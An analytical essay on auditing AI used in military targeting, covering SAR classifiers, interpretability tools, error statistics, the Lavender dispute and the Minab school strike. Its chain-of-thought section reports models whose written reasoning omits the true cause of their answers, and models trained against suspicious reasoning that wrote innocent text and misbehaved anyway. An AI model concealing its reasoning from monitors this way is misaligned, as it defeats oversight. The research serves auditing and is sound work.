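Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM heat maps to find a problem in a network that labelled MSTAR radar images with 97.6 percent accuracy. For six of the ten vehicles, the network relied on clutter, the radar term for the ground around the target. The MSTAR training and test images share the same clutter, so a network can score well by learning to recognise the ground around each vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts this and several similar findings going back to 2004.

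A saliency map can give an auditor a good lead by showing which parts of an image the network was sensitive to, but it does not show what the network responded to there. If the map highlights the bed of a lorry, the cause might be the cargo, the outline or the shadow. Some maps also depend little on the trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, which erased what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation, another popular method, stayed almost the same.

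Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each part of an image a number instead of a colour. Suppose the T-72 score is 0.10 for a blank image, 0.60 with only the vehicle visible, 0.50 with only the background and 0.90 with both. Adding the vehicle first raises the score by 0.50, and adding it second raises it by 0.40, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives the background 0.35, and the two values add up to the whole rise of 0.80. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the Shapley value of clutter to measure how far a network had overfitted to the background. An auditor could set a limit on that number, which she can't easily do with a heat map. But the number depends on choices that someone has to disclose, above all what fills the space when a region is "absent". Splitting credit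 evenly between parts that work together is a convention.

### Changing the input

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, for example "without the lorries, the score would have been 0.71." Anyone who can run the model can check this, and the check is evidence of cause because the tester changes one thing and observes the result. Such explanations are still easy to abuse, because many different changes might have brought the warehouse below its threshold and a vendor may present the one that sounds most sensible. Deleting lorries from an image can also delete their shadows, so the test may change two things.

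Two similar radar experiments show how much the results depend on the experiments' design. Belloni and colleagues, in work that Shaya reviews, removed the clutter from the test images of an already trained classifier. Accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, almost as low as when they masked the vehicle (27 percent). Shaya instead trained new networks on masked images. Accuracy was 98.5 percent with only the vehicle visible. It was 73.3 percent with the vehicle blacked out and only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground visible, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

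Shaya's networks show that the vehicle and the ground each contain enough information for a high score. Belloni's test examines what one particular network had come to depend on, so it is the better model for auditing a system in service. However, the classifier had not been trained on images with the clutter removed, so part of the fall in performance may be due to their unfamiliarity.

With language models, researchers can now run such experiments by the thousand. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called CHIVE, in which one AI model looks for odd behaviour in another, then repeatedly edits the prompt and samples new answers to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the highest value the code could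 return. After the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 answers. An investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs a dollar or two. At that price, "we couldn't find out what drove the output" is a weak excuse for any model that an investigator is allowed to rerun.

### Reading the activations

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs. If researchers could identify concepts in these numbers, they might see which concepts the model was using. But a single activation is usually involved in many unrelated concepts. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. People or other models then label each feature according to the inputs that activate it.

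*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that a feature's label is a hypothesis. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, or let a researcher steer the sentiment of the model's output, without being what the model uses to judge sentiment, so each of these claims needs a separate test. In targeting, an active feature labelled "weapons" would not prove that signs of weapons produced the nomination.

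In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that sparse autoencoders find are real. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, four leading autoencoder designs all reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the best recovered 43 percent. On real language models, autoencoders with parts frozen at or near random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual measures, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. A good score on those measures is therefore not proof that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

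Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool, made by training one copy of a model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A more accurate reconstruction indicates a better description. Anthropic tried the tool on a model that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors with the tool discovered the motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time, and those without it less than 3 percent. The descriptions sometimes include verifiably false details, such as a phrase that appears nowhere in the text, and Anthropic looks for themes across many descriptions instead of relying on any one.

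Karvonen and colleagues tested this tool, sparse autoencoders and a third activation reader on a harder task. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Agents that could also query one of the tools did no better than agents that had only the transcript. This held for both target models and for agents from three companies. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural language descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

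These results are compatible. Anthropic planted the motivation that its auditors were looking for, whereas the CHIVE behaviours arose naturally, as a targeting model's errors normally would. The CHIVE behaviours were also mostly simple, and in a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may do better on sophisticated ones such as deliberate concealment. They would still treat causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence. Military auditors can therefore use activation readers to propose a cause, but they then have to test it by changing the input.

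### A model's own reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may not give the actual reason for an answer, even though it seems an easier way to explain one. With models like Claude now inside Maven, users could file it as the reason for a nomination.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that for a model's written reasoning to explain its answer, each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the text must disclose every important cause. They also ask that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, although they concede that a model could report bad reasoning faithfully.

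Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer by planting a cause and checking whether the text mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied greatly from task to task. In 2025 Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and tested models trained specifically to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

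Results from 2026 are better on average but vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same kinds of hints on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The rates also depend on how responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates almost 13 points apart.

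Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the working text but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. An officer who reads only a two-line justification may therefore miss a cause that appears in the model's working text.

Planted hints are also an easy case, since the researcher knows what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues report that when Hase and Potts trained models to give more faithful reasoning, the models gained 35 points in the hint setting but only 2 on more general questions. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) worked without hints. They restarted a model's reasoning 50 times from each step and measured how the chance of reaching the same final answer changed. In one geometry problem, two steps read almost identically, as the model checking for an error, but one had no effect and the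 other raised the chance from about 52 to 94 percent. AI judges that read only the text identified the important steps better than a crude baseline did, but fell far short of what the measurements would have allowed. Most of this work used small models on mathematics problems, so the exact gap may not carry over to a large model reading intelligence reports.

Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, and the text is then part of the computation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task, and Du and colleagues found that responses to harder problems contained consequential steps more often. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning text is useful for monitoring, since a written plan to cheat is revealing even if the text is incomplete. Auditors should therefore read it, but text with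 no sign of misconduct proves little, especially if the developer has trained the model to produce text that reviewers like. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when training penalised suspicious reasoning, models learned to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway.

In routine targeting, the model may be doing an easy task thousands of times, and easy tasks are where its chain of thought is least likely to reflect how it reached its answer. Engineers still rely on it. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, and in 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain of thought being faithful.

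### What an auditor can learn from outside

An auditor can learn a good deal about a model without examining its internals, provided she can run it on inputs of her choice. Shaya compared ConvNeXt with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1 percent on MSTAR. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent and ConvNeXt 73.3, so SARATR-X had learned more from the surrounding ground, although one might expect radar pretraining to make it focus more on vehicles. The accuracy on the original images did not reveal this difference. Shaya recommends reporting such controls next to any accuracy figure, and a procurement office could write that requirement into a contract.

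She can also put a limit on how often the system fails. Suppose she runs *n* cases with known answers and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

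*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three in statistics, an auditor who sees no failures in 300 trials can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 in all if one failure occurs.

At the pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran, with 2,000 targets in 96 hours, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about two wrong targets. A system that had passed 300 trials without a failure could produce twenty in the same period and still be within its bound. The true rate may be far lower in either case, because the bound is only the highest rate that testing has not ruled out.

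The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. Shaya points out that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical. If a tester images 30 lorries from 100 angles each, and the network tends to get a given lorry right or wrong from every angle, she effectively has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and her bound is about 1 in 10.

### When the test no longer applies

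The trials must also be representative, with the same mixture of conditions as the cases the system will handle in use. A change in that mixture is called distribution shift. After a shift, the old results are still correct for the old conditions but may not hold for the new ones.

A change of terrain alone can make a network much less accurate. Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, and trained a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was 96.8 percent accurate on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8 percent accurate on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Blacking out the background raised the latter figure to 30.8 percent, so the background information that had helped the network in training was causing errors in the new scenes.

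Even a small share of unfamiliar cases can make a system fail far more often in the field than it did in testing. Suppose a system fails at most once in 1,000 cases under test conditions, but 5 percent of its cases in the field come from new terrain, where it fails 77 percent of the time, as Shaya's network did. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.77, or about 4 percent, which is about forty times the tested bound. The 77 percent is only an illustration, because telling apart 40 types of vehicle is harder than telling a tank from a bus, but the same calculation applies to any task.

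A change of sensor or viewing angle similarly reduces accuracy. When the radar's downward viewing angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, Shaya's networks averaged 57 percent accuracy. This fell to 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed fixed. Accuracy was even lower for vehicle types that lacked training images at the new angle when most other types had them. At a 45-degree gap, it was 9.0 percent for those types, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had such images. The network mostly assigned them to types it had seen from that angle. A school bus missing from such a library would be classified as one of the vehicles in it.

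Software updates also undermine the test. *Algorithmic fog of war* warns about systems that continue learning in the field, because the model in use is no longer the one that passed. The count of clean trials should return to zero after retraining, a new sensor or a move to new terrain, unless someone can show that the change makes no difference.

An enemy is a harder problem than new terrain because he looks for the model's failures. A disguise that fools the classifier may be so rare in ordinary images that 3,000 random trials would never include it, but once an enemy discovers it, he can use it every day. The failure rate then depends on his choices, which no prewar sample contains. Civilians also change their behavior. If they learn that aircraft strike the roads in daylight, they start moving food at night, and a model that learned to associate night traffic with weapons will give their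 lorries a higher score.

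## What secrecy, missing outcomes and speed do to an audit

The radar experiments worked because the researchers could run the networks as often as they liked and knew which vehicle was in every image. An auditor of a wartime targeting system may have neither advantage, and the analysts whose decisions she is checking may have spent only seconds on each target. The Israeli system known as Lavender raises all these difficulties, and outsiders still disagree about what it is.

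### Two accounts of Lavender

*Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. According to them, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and judged 90 percent correct, and the army approved the system for general use. An officer called B. said that he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, confirming that the target was a man. TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a reprint of the full English text, quotes him as saying he had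 "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. They also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. Their directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and their procedures require an individual assessment of each strike's expected military advantage and civilian harm. The IDF (2024) later complained of media reports that such tools select targets autonomously. Abraham's officers did not quite claim that, since B. still approved the targets.

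The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott thinks the two accounts are largely compatible. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), he suggests that the army is describing how the tools and procedures should work, while the officers are describing what happened under pressure. He notes that the army has not explicitly denied the 20-second figure.

The denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. He described positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on some people whom the army already suspects and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The training data therefore contains no group of confirmed civilians on whom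 an auditor could count false alarms.

The numbers still come from unnamed people. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims, and a former military lawyer who replied to Elliott criticised him for treating such sources as reliable. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

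### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this kind of situation a "double black box". In her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, the first box is national security decision-making, which classification hides from most of the people who might check it. The second is the AI, which is usually opaque even to its users and programmers. In Burrell's terms, deliberate secrecy surrounds a system that would be opaque even without it.

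Deeks argues that national security secrecy and the opacity of AI each make the other harder to penetrate. A legislator who wants to know whether a strike was lawful has to find out that it happened, then whether AI contributed, and then whether the AI's advice was any good, and she may not get past the second step. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's 2025 book, notes that Congress may not know whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Courts offer little help because, as Deeks said in a lecture described by Handrinos (2026) in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, they must wait for someone to bring a case and then largely defer to the executive.

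Because of secrecy, Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the Israeli army used its digital tools in Gaza. Some of its best evidence came from an apparent mistake, and oversight can't depend on such mistakes. In May 2024 it found what looked like operational data in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, including population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census.

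Wider access would remove most of this obstacle. If Lavender's screens log when an analyst opens and approves a file, a cleared inspector could quickly settle the dispute over whether analysts spend only about 20 seconds on each one. Marijan expects militaries to evaluate such systems internally but thinks an extensive outside audit is unlikely to be possible. Cryptographic methods can prove some facts about a secret record without revealing it, but someone would still have to make the army use them.

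Giving overseers access also requires specifying what they will see. Deeks proposes that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a statute modelled on the covert action statute, under which the executive reports to Congress. Patel points out that such reports suit separate, identifiable operations, whereas battlefield software may run around the clock. Legislators would have to decide which of the software's thousands of outputs the executive should report.

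A security clearance may not be enough to audit a system that a company built. Deeks warns, in a passage Patel quotes, that companies might misrepresent how reliable their systems are or "resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government". The army can then lack access to the data or algorithms behind its own software. Government lawyers will also find it harder to trace the training data when a contractor trained the system.

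Trade secrecy does not seem to have been the problem with Lavender. A military data science team trained it, and one of Abraham's sources, who had worked with that team, could describe the training data. He objected that the data included civil defence workers. For commercial systems, the remedy is wider access, which an army has the most leverage to demand before it signs the contract. Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain the government on their own initiative, because they have pushed hard for national security agencies to adopt AI.

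### One classifier, four error rates

An auditor who has all the access she wants could still get a misleading error rate for the system, even if everyone is honest.

A hypothetical territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are combatants. A classifier correctly flags 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other adults.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
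| Combatants | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Others | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

For someone deciding whether to bomb a person on the list, the relevant error rate is the share of people on the list who are not combatants. That is 9,700 of 36,700, or about 26 percent. But a spokesman could truthfully say that the error rate is 1 percent (the share of non-combatants whom the system flags), 1.3 percent (the share of all adults it classifies wrongly) or 10 percent (the share of combatants it misses).

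The list contains so many errors because non-combatants outnumber combatants by about 32 to 1, so 1 percent of them is still a lot of people. If *p* is the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of combatants the system finds and *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, then

share of the list wrongly flagged = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

The share therefore depends on the population as well as the software. If only 10,000 of the million adults were combatants, the same classifier would flag 9,000 of them and 9,900 other people, so more than half of the people on its list would be wrongly flagged. A test report from a place with more combatants would not show this higher share of errors.

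Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent came from a sample of people the system had selected, so it corresponds to the 26 percent in the example, not the 1 percent. Applied to 37,000 people, that rate would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Fortune summarised the same finding as 90 percent accuracy "in identifying militants", which a reader could easily take to mean that Lavender found 90 percent of all militants. The invented classifier finds 90 percent of militants, but it is wrong about a quarter of the people on its list.

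It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. In one passage of Abraham's article, the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", but in another, the 10 percent counted as errors are people who did not belong to its military wing. An employee of a Hamas-run ministry could be a correct result by the first standard and an error by the second. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate would probably lie between about 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000.

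### When nobody goes back to look

To fill in the table for a real system, the auditor needs to know who was actually a combatant. If she knew this for everyone flagged, she could calculate the 26 percent. She still couldn't calculate the 1 percent or the 10 percent, because these also require the true status of the 963,300 people the system did not flag, and nobody investigates that many.

After a strike, investigators may be unable to establish even the status of the flagged people. The explosion can destroy phones and documents and kill witnesses, the front line may keep investigators away, and sometimes the army decides not to check. According to the reprint from TRANSCEND Media Service, Israeli intelligence used to check after such strikes whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said that in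 this war the army dropped the check for junior militants marked by AI, to save time. They said it learned from the air force whether the building had blown up and checked nothing further.

Continuing to check only the senior targets, as the sources described, does not solve the problem. Suppose an army follows up a tenth of its strikes, all of them on senior commanders, and finds that 5 percent hit the wrong person. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.5 percent, if all the remaining strikes hit the right person, to 90.5 percent, if none did. The army probably also researched the senior targets more carefully, so their error rate may not apply to the rest.

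One officer said the army relied on Lavender because it treated mistakes "statistically", accepting that the machine might be wrong about a particular man because it was right often enough. B. added that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, and he may have been right about the soldier. But the policy depended on a current accuracy rate, and the army had reportedly stopped collecting the outcomes needed to calculate one. It seems that no one measured how often the grieving soldiers were wrong, either.

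The army recorded some outcomes. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a classified database that, by May 2025, listed about 8,900 operatives as killed, 7,330 of them with certainty and 1,570 as "probably dead". A source said a specific piece of intelligence supported each entry listed as certain. Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* (2025) compares the 8,900 with a total death toll of more than 53,000.

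The 83 percent is not Lavender's error rate, because the dead include bystanders killed beside correctly identified targets and people killed in attacks unrelated to Lavender, and because the calculation counts as a civilian any militant the army failed to name. The database, in contrast, could hide targeting errors. If the army wrongly listed a man as an operative and then killed him, his death could be recorded as a success.

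Better technology and wider access cannot restore destroyed evidence, but site visits, hospital records and interviews with relatives would recover some of the lost information. Before the evidence is gone, an army can also draw a random sample of target nominations and have a second team judge them without seeing the score. The Israeli army's check of several hundred names was a reasonable start, but the army reportedly did it only once and then relied on it for tens of thousands of people.

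### What an opponent could learn

Armies also keep their methods secret because an enemy who knew them could evade them. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 gave examples of features that could raise a person's score in a "target machine" like Lavender, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. A militant who knew this could lower his score by keeping the same phone.

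Suppose half the combatants whom the classifier used to find in the invented territory learn to avoid it. It now flags 13,500 combatants and the same 9,700 non-combatants, so the wrongly flagged share of the list rises from 26 to 42 percent. Civilians are less likely to study the rules and may be unable to change what gets them flagged. A displaced family, for example, can't stop changing its address.

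This is a good reason to keep features and their weights secret, although the commander published some examples himself. It is a much weaker reason to conceal how many people a system has marked, how large the test sample was, what the checkers counted as an error or how long a typical review takes. Knowing that an analyst spent 20 seconds on his file doesn't help a militant hide. Some test results do need protection, because the enemy could use an error rate for each type of terrain, for example, to choose where to hide vehicles.

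Letting only cleared auditors see the sensitive details limits leaks, but opponents also learn about a system by watching who gets hit. Neither technology nor access restrictions can prevent this, so an audit of a system that an enemy is studying needs an expiry date.

### A threshold that moves

Armies also change their own systems. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to return police officers and civil defence workers. The IDF said in its statement that its legal policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war. Both accounts could be true, since an army can lower the score needed to put someone on a list without changing its legal definition of a target.

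Lowering the threshold can add far more civilians than combatants to the list. Suppose that in the invented territory it raises the share of combatants the classifier flags from 90 to 95 percent, and the share of other people it wrongly flags from 1 to 3 percent. The list gains 1,500 combatants and 19,400 other people. Just over half the people on it are now not combatants, so the error rate measured at the old threshold no longer applies.

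The war can also cause a distribution shift while the software stays the same. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, and in October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. Changing phones or moving may have been an informative sign in peacetime, but both became ordinary behaviour. Outsiders don't know whether Lavender used these features or whether anyone adjusted them.

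Better technology would largely solve the problem of tracking updates. A log like Ledger's in the warehouse example would show which settings produced which list, and software can rerun a fixed set of test cases whenever something changes. But an auditor would again need verified outcomes to find out whether the new setting was an improvement.

### Twenty seconds per person

Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one analyst. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 31 analysts could do in the same five weeks. Ten minutes may well be too short, and analysts who can read the underlying intelligence are scarce in a war. But a few dozen more analysts would allow a brief look at the evidence instead of a rubber stamp, so it is hard to treat the 20 seconds as unavoidable.

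Even a perfectly performed 20-second check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had handed to a son, a brother or some other man. In these cases, an analyst who listened for a male voice would hear one and approve the strike.

The army's public figures also suggest great haste, though they are weaker evidence about Lavender. Elliott calculates from air force announcements that Israel struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, which would give each about 17 minutes per target, and he doubts that they could review targets diligently at that pace. The former military lawyer who replied to him objected that not every target file needs a lawyer's review. Some targets were probably also sites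 the army knew about before the war. And according to Abraham, the army approved Lavender for general use only about two weeks into the war, so figures from the first 100 hours can't show how analysts handled its output.

Speed can also merge steps that used to leave separate records. Sylvia (2025) describes Fire Factory, a system that the IDF first used in combat in 2021 to help plan air strikes quickly by analysing large amounts of data. Elliott worries that the system combines developing a target with choosing how to attack it, and wants intelligence and operations staff to remain clearly distinct. The former lawyer replied that they work closely together for good reason, and that a firewall between them would increase the risk to civilians. If the record shows who made each decision, an auditor does not have to settle that dispute.

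The army reportedly used faster software to produce more targets, though it could in principle have given analysts more time for each person. The IDF had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. One officer told Abraham that if a strike fell through, another 36,000 people were waiting. Another defended the pace by saying it wasn't worth investing manpower and time in a junior militant.

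Giving analysts little time to review each nomination is a decision about priorities, and neither better technology nor wider access will reverse it. Commanders can set a minimum review time, and a log can show whether analysts keep to it, but an analyst can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. A better test would be to plant some nominations known to be wrong, block them from reaching a strike list, and count how many the analysts reject.

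## The Minab school strike as a test of what an audit must cover

The American target list for Iran contained a nomination that was a real error, not one planted as a test. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

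The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, so the public account comes mostly from unnamed officials, satellite images and UN investigators. These sources conflict on some important points, including the part AI played.

### What happened on 28 February

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. The school itself was on an American target list, according to Newser's *Iranian School Appeared on US List of Targets* (2026), which summarises The Washington Post. The missiles that hit it had not strayed from the base. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports at least six strikes on the compound and a seventh on the school. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports the US military investigators' preliminary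 finding that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

Airwars says at least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy. The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*, summarising investigations by news organisations, Amnesty International and the open-source group Bellingcat, describes three impacts from Tomahawk cruise missiles. The second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first.

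Early death tolls were higher than later ones. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) cited Iranian state media's figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. According to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), Minab's prosecutor later gave a total of 156, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The September report of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children.

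US officials have also changed their explanations. President Trump at first blamed Iran, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. By June the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The Yeshiva World reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, claimed the school was an active cruise missile site. If he is right, the target data was still correct that the site was military, and the preliminary finding of a mistake is wrong. The UN mission, however, called the building a clearly identifiable school.

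### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven, supplied by Palantir, combines surveillance, intelligence and other data so that staff can find and manage targets in one place. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that intelligence agencies use Maven to build "target databases". Specialised analysts designate a building years in advance, with layers of oversight. Once the building is in the database, it might not be reviewed again until someone considers a strike.

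Reports conflict over what Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, contributes. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a nomination as soon as an analyst forwards it. The difference still matters to an auditor. If Claude only identified places, a person chose the targets and must explain those choices, but if Claude proposed the targets, that person was a reviewer and the auditor must find out how long the review took.

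Maven is the modern part of the system, but the official record of targets, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. It is unclear how an entry passes from MIDB into Maven, and whether information about its age is transferred too.

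### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 show the future school and the base on one site. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to the Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. By December 2025, images showed people playing in the yard.

The database entry did not reflect these changes. The Los Angeles Times says it listed the building as a naval facility, while Newser's summary of the Post says it was listed as a factory. According to the New York Times, one reason for the neglect is that the DIA had historically concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea rather than Iran's navy, which Trump made a top priority of the war.

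At least one analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, the Los Angeles Times found, but the tool had no link to the official target database and the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. In a July 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school stayed on the list after American intelligence "warned that it should be removed", which describes something stronger than a note about new walls. The inquiry would have to establish whether the problem was a note that nobody could see, which would be a failure of software and procedure, or a warning that somebody read and set aside, which would be a failure of judgement.

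Newswav, citing the Post, says that the military added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the war. According to CNN, whose account Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026) retells at length, Pentagon leaders then kept pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts short of time first updated the entries for targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the school's, were still out of date when the bombing began.

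Both databases, MIDB and MARS, contained warnings that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the alerts appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets, and Common Dreams quotes messages that the old intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

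The optional vetting by intelligence agencies was one more chance to catch the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for the vetting.

Reports also disagree about the age of the images, which affects the diagnosis. CNN's sources spoke of ten-year-old intelligence, while The New York Times said the imagery was seven years old. An image from 2019, the year the analyst noticed the changes, should already have shown the separate entrances and the play area. If the Times is right, old images can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody compared the image with the label, or somebody did and the correction was not acted on.

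### Human error and Maven's recommendation

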